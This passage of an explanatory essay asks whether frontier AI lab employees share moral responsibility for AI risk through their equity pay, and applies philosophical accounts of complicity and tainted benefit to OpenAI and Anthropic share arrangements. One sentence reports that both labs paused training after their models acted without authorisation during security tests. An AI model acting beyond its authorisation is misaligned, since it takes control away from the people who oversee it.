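# Equity pay and complicity: do AI lab employees share responsibility for risks they profit from?

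## What stake do AI lab employees have in their companies?

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options or profit-sharing units that give employees a stake in the company's value. Technology startups have done this for decades because young companies are short of cash and can offer equity instead. Frontier labs are unusual because some of the people who stand to get rich think the product could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research into making AI systems reliably do what people want. In September 2026, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with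 our lives'*.

An employee in that position invites three accusations, which are often made together: that they are helping to create the danger, that they are getting rich from it, and that they are too well paid to see it clearly. A person can be open to one of these and not the others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the employee owns, when it vests, and when they can sell or give it away.

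### From grant to sale

An equity grant is a promise, made in the offer letter, of a certain number of shares or units. An ordinary share makes its holder a part-owner of the company. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a free share once they have met certain conditions. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If that price is $10 and the shares later sell for $100, the holder can buy a $100 share for $10. If the shares only ever sell for $8, the option is worthless, but an RSU would still be worth $8.

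For years, OpenAI offered a different kind of stake, called profit participation units, or PPUs. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, with caps on what investors and employees could earn from it. Raines explains in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* that a PPU gave its holder a percentage of the company's future profits but no ownership. Employees did not have to buy anything, as they do when they exercise an option. OpenAI based the value it quoted to new hires on the latest price at which investors had bought units from existing staff. OpenAI was then on course to lose as much as $5 billion in 2024, and PPUs would pay nothing if it never made a profit. Until it did, a PPU was worth only what a buyer would pay for it.

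That arrangement ended in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. All equity holders now own the same kind of traditional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which puts the nonprofit foundation's stake at 26 percent, Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent, and the combined stake of investors and current and former employees at 47 percent. The old PPUs became common stock and newer grants are often RSUs, as the wealth manager Aspiriant notes in *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026). Staff who once held a capped claim on profits now hold shares that rise with the company's value without a cap.

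Vesting is the schedule by which promised equity becomes the employee's own. PPUs vested over four years, a quarter each year. Many startups add a one-year "cliff", which means that employees who leave within the first year get none of their equity, and those who stay get the first quarter all at once. OpenAI dropped its cliff in late 2025, which Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, attributed to competition for scarce engineers. An employee who resigns halfway through the schedule normally keeps the vested half and gives up the rest, but until a public row in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested units at risk.

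Vested shares in a private company have no public market, and *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) describes how employees can owe tax on them before they have been able to sell any. Employees usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. In December 2024, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share, when the company was valued at $157 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees stood to be paid, and that only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part. The company decides when such a sale happens, who may join it and how much each person may sell. An employee who comes to think the work is wrong can therefore resign at any time, but usually has to wait for a tender offer to sell their shares.

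A public listing lets employees sell their shares on an exchange, but usually only after a lockup, a fixed period in which insiders promise not to sell so that a sudden flood of staff shares doesn't push down the price. Lockups customarily last 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it locked up most holders for up to 180 days and its founders for up to 365, with earlier release possible after certain quarterly results. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, while those employees still could not sell most of their shares.

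(Google DeepMind is simpler. It belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, so its staff deal in a stock with a daily market, and in one whose price depends on a great deal besides AI.)

### How much money is involved

The best public figure for equity as a part of pay is for OpenAI in 2025. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that the company had roughly 4,000 employees. The average grant was about six times what Google was granting when it went public in the early 2000s, adjusted for inflation, and total stock compensation equaled 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Salaries for many roles start at a little over $200,000. Equity of $1.5 million would make up 88 percent of the combined total for someone with a $200,000 salary, and 75 percent for someone with a $500,000 salary. These percentages don't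 describe a typical employee, because a small number of star researchers with enormous grants raise the mean, and the median is very likely lower. Still, the median would have to be about a seventh of the mean before equity no longer exceeded a $200,000 salary.

Employees have already turned much of this into cash. By June 2026 OpenAI had held at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, according to reporting by The Information that Wilson summarises. Most of that came from one sale in October 2025, when staff sold $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. Around 600 people took part and made about $11 million each on average, and up to 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by American Bazaar. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff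 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). That brings the total to more than $16 billion. The share-registry firm Carta counted about $1.7 billion of staff sales across private companies in all of 2025, a total that cannot include OpenAI because its October sale alone was nearly four times as large.

Anthropic started later and smaller. Its first buyback, in May 2025, let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20 percent of their holdings, with a ceiling of $2 million each. The price was $56.09 a share, which valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to McKay, in *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. By February 2026 the company was preparing a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender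 Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported. In November it sold shares to the public at $83, for a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. (The two share prices mislead if read side by side. The first implies about 1.1 billion shares and the second about 18 billion, so most of the gain is in the number of shares. The company's value went up some 24 times, and a long-serving employee's stake by somewhat less, because new investors had diluted it.)

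On two of these occasions, staff sold less than they might have. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion in October 2025, but employees sold well under that amount. In early 2026, investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from Anthropic's staff, who sold less than that. One likely reason, 金融界 suggests, is that some of them expected a better price after the listing. If so, their expectation has proved right on paper. These shortfalls are weak evidence about anyone's ethics, because tax, per-person caps and optimism would all produce the same result. Still, employees hold some of their current equity because they chose to keep it, so not all of them can later claim that they had no way to sell.

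Shares can also carry votes. Anthropic is about to issue, or has just issued, a separate class of stock to all employees except its co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to list its shares, this Class E stock carries votes only on certain limited matters and has no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as giving the founders and employees, acting together, the power to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the board. An ordinary engineer's fraction of that power is tiny, but having any vote on what a company does puts an employee in a different position from someone who only works there.

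### Three charges against the shareholding employee

Three things a critic might hold against such an employee are worth naming separately.

Complicity is responsibility for a share in someone else's wrong, which philosophers call the principal wrong, usually through knowing contribution to it. Here the main actor would be the lab, and the employee would contribute primarily through their work. It is less clear what their shares add. When an employee sells shares to SoftBank, the lab gets none of the money, and holding vested shares sends it no money either. Accepting equity in place of a higher salary does leave the lab with more cash for computers, which is a kind of contribution, though a small one compared with three years of engineering.

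A *tainted benefit* is a gain that came from a wrong. It is morally objectionable for an employee to keep it because of where it came from, even if keeping it causes no new harm. The objection is to the money, so it could apply to somebody who did nothing to bring the wrong about.

An employee who holds equity in their lab has a conflict of interest, because a private interest could improperly influence a judgment they are trusted to make for others. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict of interest even if she would have ruled the same way without them, so the conflict can be established without knowing what influenced her. Whether equity actually affects employees' judgment is a separate, empirical question.

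Suppose a lab releases a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous, and that the release is plainly wrong. An academic on loan from a university, which still pays her salary, knowingly helped prepare the model and owns no shares in the lab. She contributed to the release but gained nothing from it and had no financial stake in it. A former office manager left the lab two years before anyone thought of the model, and the vested shares he kept have doubled in price because of it. He contributed nothing to the release and had no judgment to make about it, but he has a gain to justify. A risk evaluator, an employee whose work informs or decides whether a model is safe to train or release, approved an earlier, harmless model while she held a large block of shares. She sold all her shares and left before the dangerous model existed. She had no part in the wrong and didn't profit from it,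 but she did have a conflict of interest when she approved the earlier model, even though her verdict was correct.

Most employees are in all three positions at once, which makes the charges easy to confuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is an exception, since he owned no equity in the company as of February 2026, as Fore notes. If OpenAI is doing something wrong, hardly anyone would think his lack of equity clears him of contributing to it. Equally, showing that a safety researcher owns $5 million of stock establishes a conflict of interest, but not that the researcher did any harm.

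### Whether the labs are doing anything wrong

Contribution and tainted benefit both depend on the premise that the company is doing something wrong, which many people at the labs would reject. If the company is not doing wrong, employees have no wrong to be complicit in, and the money they receive is not tainted. Compromised judgment does not depend on that premise, because an evaluator at a blameless company can still have a conflict of interest. Hospitals and courts have rules about such conflicts, and people don't take those rules as evidence that the institutions are doing wrong.

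Criticism of the labs increasingly comes from inside them. Jacob Coxon, who researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Nolan reports that Coxon thinks neither company is acting responsibly. He says OpenAI's staff have not grasped what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff have but race anyway. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed much of this. Hubinger, in addition to giving his 10 percent estimate, said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that concern rises with seniority and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." On this view, the companies are knowingly exposing everyone alive to a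 serious chance of death, without asking them, for a technology the companies do not know how to control.

Defenders of the labs share these fears, but argue that other companies will build powerful AI anyway and take less care. In their view, a careful company at the front of the field has the best chance of working out how to build it safely, and if it left, a worse one would take its place. Anthropic states its public benefit purpose in its filing as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation during security tests. Executives at both companies also say that more capable models mostly follow their users' intentions better, so progress and safety need not conflict, though they acknowledge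 that such models can do more damage when they fail.

The two sides disagree less about the size of the risk than about whether a lab's participation raises or lowers it. To use made-up numbers, since nobody can measure the real ones, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent with their lab in the race and 12 percent without it has a coherent reason to work there, but they would lose that reason if they thought the chance without it was 8 percent. So a person who builds AI can sincerely believe it may kill everyone without admitting wrongdoing. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 that called for tools to slow down automated AI development, and an employee can sign such a letter in good faith while thinking that their own employer should not slow down alone.

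The careful-company argument can excuse at most some labs, since they cannot all be more careful than the rest. It also gives each lab a reason to hurry for as long as the others do, which is close to Coxon's complaint. Mowshowitz sees this tension in Anthropic's own filing. By his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A defender can answer that competition puts any leading lab in this position, and that a lab that fell behind on principle would lose its influence, however careful it was. Even a lab that lowers the total risk may owe something to the people it puts at risk along the way, who never agreed to take that risk.

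Share ownership doesn't settle any of this. But the defence rests on comparing the world with this lab to the world without it, and employees largely make that comparison themselves, while holding shares that are worth much more if the lab carries on.

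## Does profiting from a company's wrong make an employee complicit in it?

Suppose the critics are right, and a lab wrongs people by building ever more powerful models that it does not know how to control. An engineer who knowingly helps to build them then bears some responsibility, whatever she earns. It is less clear whether owning shares in the lab adds to her responsibility, or whether it could make someone complicit who did none of the work. The leading definitions of complicity do not mention gain. Philosophers who think gain matters mostly have in mind a wrong other than complicity, or a debt that the gain creates.

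### What makes someone complicit

In *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intend to do their part in it, even if their part made no difference to the result. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of planes flew, and the city would probably still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind. If people were accountable only for the difference they made individually, none of the airmen would be accountable for Dresden. Kutz rejects that conclusion and holds all of them accountable because each meant to do his part in the raid.

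Kutz's account fits a frontier lab well. Thousands of people work on a model, hardly any of them could stop it by staying home, and nearly all of them intend to do their part in building it. Pay doesn't affect whether they meet Kutz's test, because an airman who flew for a bonus and one who flew for nothing had the same intention to take part, as do two engineers on different contracts. Shares could matter to the test only if owning them were itself a way of taking part. That is plausible for someone who puts new money into a lab so that it can train its next model, but much less plausible for someone who simply hasn't sold their shares.

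Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity doesn't require a participatory intention. They count a person as complicit if she knew, or could and should have known, that her act might contribute to someone else's wrong, even if her own purpose was entirely different. One of their cases is the aid organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps with and through the militias responsible for the genocide. The aid workers wanted to feed refugees and had no wish to join the militias' project, but they could still be complicit in it.

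This standard does require a contribution, or at least an act that could have contributed. In a later summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin say that "causally inert" involvement falls short of complicity, and they suggest that pardoning a wrong wholly in the past may be causally inert. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, likewise argues that an accomplice must perform some contributing action. This counts against the idea that profit alone makes people complicit, because someone can receive money from a wrong without contributing to it.

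Once someone has crossed the threshold, Lepora and Goodin grade how much blame she deserves. The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes their formula out like this:

*blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)*

Badness is how bad the principal wrong is. Responsibility depends on whether the employee acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. If any of these is missing, both responsibility and blame are zero, which is why a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is blameless. Contribution depends on how close her act is to the wrong in the causal chain, whether its effects can be reversed, and what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. We can estimate centrality by listing the ways the wrong might come about, weighting each by its probability, and finding the proportion in which her act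 would be necessary. A back-up assassin whose shot turns out not to matter still has some centrality, because the first assassin's gun might have jammed. An engineer whom the lab could replace within a month also has some, but not much.

The formula has no term for benefit. Lepora and Goodin describe one scientist who works on a nuclear bomb purely for pay, to somebody else's specification, and another who helped draw up the plan, and they consider both complicit. The hired scientist's pay explains why he did the work without caring about the plan, so if anything it suggests that he shared the plan's purpose less.

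Equity is a different sort of pay in this respect. A fixed salary gives an employee a reason to do her job, whereas shares also give her a reason to want the company's plan to succeed. So benefit might get into the formula through shared purpose. Take some invented numbers: the badness of the wrong is 100 and both people are fully responsible. A junior engineer with a contribution of 0.01 has a blame score of 1, and if her shares add 1 for shared purpose, her score doubles. A chief scientist with a contribution of 0.5 goes from 50 to 51. On this arithmetic, equity matters most for the people who do least. (That may be a defect in the formula. Badness does not multiply the second term, so sharing a thief's purpose costs as much as sharing a murderer's, unless the measure of shared purpose already allows for how bad the purpose is.)

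Nobody at a lab is trying to cause a catastrophe. An engineer who holds shares wants the share price to rise and would be delighted if it rose safely. Lepora and Goodin judge most harshly the people who approve of the wrong and share the wrongdoer's wrongful purposes. If only wrongful purposes count, her shares add nothing to her complicity. They do add something if we count whatever purpose leads the lab to take the risk, such as beating its rivals or making money. Ordinary judgments seem to lean towards this wider reading. Suppose a factory owner has the fire doors locked to reduce theft, though he doesn't want a fire. Most people would think worse of a foreman who locked them for a cut of the savings than of one who did it for his usual wage, at least if the cut was why he agreed.

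### Five arguments that gain matters

Some philosophers think that people who gain from a wrong owe something even if they had no part in it. Their arguments started mostly with global poverty and historical injustice. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge claimed that citizens of rich countries have a strict duty not to contribute to the unjust impoverishment of others or profit from it. Anwander (2005), in *Contributing and Benefiting*, accepts the duty not to contribute but rejects the duty not to profit. He thinks that people who support an unjust economic order harm its victims and usually profit from supporting it, but that this doesn't show that profiting itself does harm. He allows that benefiting can still give people a positive duty to do something for the victims, but he doubts that this duty is a matter of compensation.

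If Anwander is right, an engineer with shares has two reasons to help the people her lab wrongs, but her shares do not amount to a second wrong. Barry and Wiens (2014) discuss Pogge's reply at length in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. Shoppers in rich countries buy clothes that are cheap because somebody underpaid the workers who sewed them. Pogge thinks the shoppers are taking advantage of an injustice and gaining from it, even though they did not set the wages. But the shoppers also pay the factories, so it is hard to tell whether we are troubled by their gain or by their payments. The example may therefore show only what Anwander already accepts.

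Avia Pasternak's argument centers on whether the beneficiary chose to benefit. According to Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Pasternak's 2014 paper *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* rests on the premise that everyone has a duty not to profit from other people's suffering or exploit the wrongs done to them. A voluntary beneficiary, who could have declined the gain, breaches that duty and so owes a penalty on top of what an innocent beneficiary would owe. Unterreiner gives the example of someone who sells tickets to an unjust execution. This argument comes closest to the common complaint about AI lab staff, because they can refuse equity and, at certain times, sell it. If it applies to them, they would be committing a wrong of their own, separate from any share in the lab's.

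Unterreiner objects to penalizing everyone who voluntarily benefits from a wrong. In the film *Thank You for Smoking*, a tobacco lobbyist accuses an anti-smoking campaigner of wanting a teenage cancer patient to die, because deaths increase the campaigner's budget. The campaigner does benefit from the tobacco industry's wrongs, and he could have chosen another job, but it would be perverse to penalize him. Unterreiner proposes that what voluntary beneficiaries owe should depend on the quality of will behind their choice. People who use an injustice to enrich themselves owe a lot, while those who profit as a side effect of pursuing something good owe less.

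A safety researcher at a frontier lab might claim to be in the campaigner's position, since her job exists because AI is dangerous. That seems fair for her salary, but her shares gain value when the lab sells more of the technology she worries about. She is more like a campaigner who accepts part of his pay in tobacco stock. Nothing he does against smoking raises the stock's value, though he may be sincere and may have had no better offer.

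Most of the debate treats people who could not have avoided a gain as innocent. Goodin and Pasternak (2016), in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, argue that some of them are not, because they intend in certain ways to benefit, and it is wrong to form such an intention and act on it. For example, a shopkeeper on the only road out of a town might hear that a militia will soon drive the inhabitants out. He can't prevent it, and refugees will buy his water whatever he does. But if he gets in extra stock and triples his prices, he is planning to profit from the expulsion.

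This argument is hard to apply to equity because everyone who holds shares intends to benefit from something, whether the company's success in general or its wrongs in particular. One test is whether the holder would be just as happy if the company reached the same share price without doing wrong. An employee who would be intends to profit from the company and only foresees that its wrongs may raise the price. But if she keeps her shares because she expects the lab to skip its safety tests and beat a competitor to market, she intends to profit from the wrong. Probably very few employees do this, but the argument applies to them even in months when they can't sell.

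Barry and Wiens try to explain the duties of beneficiaries in terms of contribution to harm. They argue that benefiting creates a duty only when receiving and keeping the gain *sustains* a wrongful harm, which can happen in two ways. The beneficiary may hold something to which the victim has a claim, such as a stolen car. Or her gain may come from a practice that violates other people's claims, and those claims may remain unresolved. Their central example is a law firm whose senior members make it systematically harder for women to win promotion. No particular woman has a claim to any particular post, so the men have nothing to hand back. But a man who rises through that system and keeps his position, without compensating the women or working for reform, helps sustain the wrong.

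Their main subject is beneficiaries who do not know about the wrong, but they add that someone who learns of it just before the benefit arrives has stronger obligations. If the man at the law firm finds out about the discrimination as he hears of his promotion, they think he should turn it down, even if this significantly harms his career and he is confident that another man will get the job in the same way. So "somebody else would have taken the equity" is not much of an excuse. If the man accepts the promotion anyway, he must make greater sacrifices to put things right than he otherwise would.

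Lab employees are like the men in that firm if the public has a claim not to bear such a risk without agreeing to it, and if the lab's value comes partly from ignoring that claim. (Whether exposing people to a risk can wrong them before any harm occurs is a hard question.) But the promoted man can submit to a new, fair evaluation, which would partly address the women's complaint. An engineer who hands her shares back to the lab leaves everybody exposed to the same danger and makes the remaining shareholders slightly richer. It is hard to see how keeping her shares sustains the wrong if giving them up would do nothing to end it. Barry and Wiens could answer that she sustains it by keeping the gain while doing nothing for reform. It is reasonable to demand that she press the lab to change, but she could do that while keeping all her shares.

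Barry and Wiens also deny that it matters whom the wrongdoer meant to benefit. In 1993, a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles during a match because he wanted Steffi Graf to regain the top ranking. Graf had nothing to do with the attack, and Barry and Wiens think that being its intended beneficiary did not make her owe Seles more than other players who gained from Seles's absence did. By the same reasoning, the fact that labs design equity grants to enrich their staff does not by itself count against the staff.

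Erik Malmqvist draws the closest link between profit and complicity. His paper *Taking Advantage of Injustice* (2013) is about deals that both sides agree to and gain from, but that are available only because one side is unjustly badly off. Sweatshop labour is the standard example. Critics usually call such deals exploitative. Malmqvist thinks this doesn't fully explain what is wrong with them, and that those who take advantage of an injustice become complicit in reproducing it. The obvious objection is that a single deal may not reproduce any injustice. Buying one T-shirt does not keep a factory running, though a clothing brand's annual order does.

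His argument fits the labs imperfectly, since an engineer makes her deal with the company and not with the people it endangers. But it does apply in one respect, because a wrong that pays many people gains defenders. A few thousand employees with millions of dollars each in a lab's stock have a reason to oppose anything that would slow the lab down, and if they act on it, they help keep the practice going. They would then be complicit through their lobbying, votes or silence, with the shares as their motive.

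### Accepting, holding, selling and leaving

An employee deals with her equity at several points, and people who say she is "profiting from the risk" rarely say which one they mean. The case for complicity is strongest when she accepts the grant, because taking equity in place of salary saves the lab cash. One person's share of that saving is small, but in 2025 OpenAI's staff together received about $6 billion in stock, an average of $1.5 million each, that the company did not have to pay in cash. Kutz's point about Dresden applies here, because nobody can escape a share in a large collective contribution by pointing out that her own part was tiny. She is also most free to say no when she is offered the grant, so Pasternak's duty and Barry and Wiens's advice to refuse apply most strongly then.

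Her knowledge at the time also matters. Lepora and Goodin judge people by what they could and should have known when they acted. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016, when it was a small nonprofit, could not have foreseen much of what it would become, but an employee who signs an offer letter after Hubinger made his extinction estimate public in September 2026 cannot plausibly claim she had no warning.

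An employee who holds vested shares gives the lab neither money nor work by holding them, and the lab would train the same models next month if she sold. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, there is therefore little or no contribution to grade, unless the shares carry votes and she uses them. The arguments from benefit apply more strongly if she can sell, because each month she keeps the shares she chooses a further gain that she could have declined. Anthropic employees whose shares are still locked up are not voluntary beneficiaries of what the company does in the meantime, though they were when they accepted the grant.

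Selling equity in a tender offer seems to involve less complicity than keeping it, although selling often looks like the most shameful step because that is when the money arrives. When the buyer is an outside investor, the lab receives nothing. When the lab itself is the buyer, as OpenAI was in August 2026, the sale takes money out of it. The seller also stops gaining from anything the lab does afterwards. She does, however, collect whatever the wrong has already earned her. Regular tender offers also make equity more attractive to new recruits, so everyone who takes part helps the lab's hiring slightly, though one seller dropping out would hardly change this.

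If an employee leaves and keeps her shares, her contribution mostly ends, but she remains responsible for what she built. If the lab still uses a training method she designed two years after she left, she is still contributing to the models that depend on it, and selling her shares would not change that. She is not complicit in new wrongs to which her work adds nothing, even if they double the value of her stock. However, Lepora and Goodin point out that acts after the event can help sustain an ongoing practice, for instance by condoning it. A former researcher who tells journalists that the lab is in safe hands may be doing that. One who resigns in protest but keeps her stock can be accused of inconsistency and has a gain to justify, but keeping the stock does not make her an accomplice.

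### Shares, cash and outside investment

Two engineers might do the same work with the same knowledge, one for $1.5 million a year in newly issued shares and the other for $1.5 million a year in cash. Because their contributions are the same, Kutz would hold them equally accountable for the models they build, and most of the factors in Lepora and Goodin's formula would be the same for both.

The difference becomes clear if the engineer with cash spends it all on new shares from the lab at the same price. Leaving tax aside, she is now exactly where her colleague is, and so is the lab, which has its $1.5 million back. Taking pay in shares is therefore like taking it in cash and investing it in the company. The first engineer contributes everything that the second does, plus what an outside investor would contribute by buying $1.5 million of new stock. (If the lab would never have paid so much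 in cash, the extra contribution shrinks accordingly.)

This also helps to judge how complicit an outside investor is when he doesn't work for the lab. If he buys new shares, he supplies the lab with capital and can be complicit in how it uses the money, provided he knew or should have known what that use would be. If he buys from an employee, he supplies nothing directly. SoftBank's purchase of OpenAI stock from staff in 2024 put less money directly into the company than one engineer does by accepting shares in place of salary she could have had. Such a purchase supports the share price, which makes it easier for the company to raise money later, but this contribution is much less direct. A typical engineer is probably more complicit than a typical small investor, because skilled people are harder to replace than money. An investor who puts several billion dollars into a funding round may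 well be more complicit than the engineer.

An engineer paid in cash also benefits from what the lab does, because her salary comes from the same customers and investors. If it is wrong to profit from the lab's conduct, that applies to a $1.5 million salary as well as to shares. People who object only to the shares need a further reason. The best one is that shares give her a continuing interest in whatever the lab does next, whereas a salary stops when she leaves and doesn't grow when the lab takes bigger risks. This does set shares apart from salary, although a cash bonus tied to the company's valuation would create the same interest without making her an owner.

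### A new wrong, a worse one or a clue to motive

For most engineers, the cash a lab saves by paying them partly in equity must be a small contribution compared with their work. Whether accepting equity is also a separate wrong, that of voluntarily benefiting from the company's wrong, depends on Pasternak's premise. Given Unterreiner's objection, that premise should apply only to people who use the wrong as a means to their own gain, which would include few employees.

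Perhaps an employee's shares are chiefly evidence of what she wants. *Benefiting from Misfortune*, by Inbar and colleagues, presents evidence that people blame those who bet on a natural disaster or on a fall in a company's stock because they perceive wicked desires behind the bet. Those bets pay out when others suffer, whereas an AI lab's shares pay out when the lab prospers and would be worthless if its technology killed everyone. An employee who holds them therefore has every reason to hope that the catastrophe never happens. At worst, her shares suggest that she is willing to let other people bear a risk for her own gain.

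Accepting equity is weak evidence even of that. Labs grant it to nearly all their staff, including both the frightened safety researcher and the colleague who thinks the fears are absurd, so owning shares is little guide to what an employee believes. Choices that differ between employees are better evidence. Some employees kept shares they could have sold in a tender offer, though they may only have expected a better price. It is stronger evidence if an employee who can choose between cash and stock takes all the stock she can get while telling her friends that the company is reckless.

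Equity makes an existing wrong worse when it leads an employee to keep contributing to it. Suppose an engineer concludes in March that her work is indefensible, but stays until June because another block of shares vests then. She has given the lab three more months of work that she believes is wrong. The wrong lies in that work, and it would be the same if she had stayed for a cash bonus. The prospect of losing unvested shares doesn't excuse her as a gun would excuse a bank teller who hands over money, because giving up a promised gain, even a very large one, is not duress.

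An employee can accept that she is complicit and still think she ought to stay. Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong may be the best thing to do on balance, as it may have been for the aid organisations in Rwanda's refugee camps. A safety researcher could say the same about working at a lab that would be more dangerous without her. That defence applies to her work, but she needs a separate reason for taking the shares, such as that the lab would not have employed her on any other terms. Similarly, an aid worker who took a percentage of whatever the militias stole could not have defended this by pointing to the good her work did, because taking the percentage did not help feed anyone.

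## Can money be tainted if taking it causes no further harm?

The former office manager whose old shares doubled in price because of a dangerous model isn't complicit in its release, and he can't make anyone safer by giving up the money. If it is still wrong for him to keep it, that must be because of where it came from. Philosophers who defend this idea mostly write about people whose countries grew rich through colonialism or by burning coal. Some think such people owe a debt to the victims, while others object to the gain itself, whoever ends up with it. Which view is right affects how much a shareholder would have to give up, and to whom.

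### The peacock hedge

According to the beneficiary pays principle, people who gain from an injustice can owe something to its victims even if they did not cause it and could not have avoided the gain. The political theorist Daniel Butt defends the principle with an example in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, and the topiarist cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour, who is away on holiday, had written to the same topiarist to order the same peacock at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home and is delighted with the hedge. When the woman knocks, he answers the door with £1,000 in an envelope, expecting the topiarist. She explains what happened and asks for the money.

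Butt thinks the neighbour should hand it over, though he admits the case divides audiences. The unposted letter shows that paying would leave the neighbour no worse off than he had already chosen to be. That matters because people have long worried about owing debts they never agreed to. The philosopher David Hume objected to paying a contractor who had repaired his house without asking him, since tradesmen could then go round Edinburgh mending whatever they liked and sending out bills. Butt's principle never requires a beneficiary to end up worse off than if the wrong had not happened.

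Butt's argument for this is about consistency. Suppose a bully throws a boy's ball over a man's fence. If the man tells the boy that this was wrong and that he wishes it hadn't happened, but won't give the ball back, he doesn't seem to mean what he says. Butt thinks the man does wrong by choosing to keep the ball, even though he had no choice about receiving it. For readers who dislike the word "obligation", Butt offers a weaker claim, that people can be blameworthy for keeping such a gain even if nobody may force them to give it up.

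The duty applies only when the wrongdoer can't pay, for example because they are dead or have no money. This makes it hard to apply to frontier labs, since Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Under Butt's principle, the office manager owes nothing to the people a lab wrongs as long as the lab can compensate them.

### Giving up the gain

Goodin and Barry go further in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*. They think disgorgement, giving up a gain because of its wrongful source, matters apart from compensating anyone. In their main example, a 50-year-old man settling his late father's estate finds proof that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. He traces the applicant who would have had his place and learns that the applicant's life went badly as a result. The man can't return his education, but Goodin and Barry think he should pay the applicant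 what he gained from it.

Goodin and Barry also consider a case in which a fire has destroyed the waiting list, so the man knows only that his victim is one of 1,000 rejected applicants. He must still give up the gain, although it's unclear who should receive it. In another case, ten people bribed their way in but only one applicant lost a place. Any one of the ten could probably compensate that applicant without the others' help, but Goodin and Barry think all ten should give up everything they gained. The money left over could pay for protecting the admissions office against bribery. Goodin (2013), in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*, recommends disgorgement partly because it requires less information than other responses to old wrongs.

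Not every gain that follows from a wrong is tainted. Goodin and Barry imagine someone who ducks into a bar to escape the smoke after a terrorist flies a plane into a building. There he meets a business partner, with whom he makes a fortune. He would not have the money without the attack, but his gain is incidental to it because nothing the victims lost has passed to him. This test is hard to apply to lab shares. The office manager's gain is hardly incidental, since the release itself raised the value of his shares. But the public lost some of its safety, and that did not pass to him in any obvious sense.

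### Parr's account of taint

Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, agrees that people should give up some gains of this kind, but denies that the victims of the particular wrong have first claim to the money. He calls the view he rejects the connection account and counts Butt, Goodin and Barry among its defenders. He imagines an embezzler who takes equal sums from two people, spends one sum on wine and puts the other into the account of a woman who knows nothing about it. She buys a circus ticket, and the embezzler disappears. On the connection account, she should compensate the person whose money reached her before she gives anything to the other victim. Parr thinks this is unfair, because both victims lost the same amount and she profited from one loss rather than the other by accident. A defender could reply that other people should compensate the second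 victim, but Parr answers that if both victims should end up with the same amount, the connection makes no difference to what either gets.

Parr thinks a gain is morally tainted when someone has it as the *intended* result of an injustice. Keeping it lets the wrongdoer's plan succeed, which Parr considers bad in itself and bad for the wrongdoer. In one case, an embezzler repents and repays the victim from other funds. The victim has no remaining claim, but Parr thinks the recipient of the embezzled money still shouldn't keep it.

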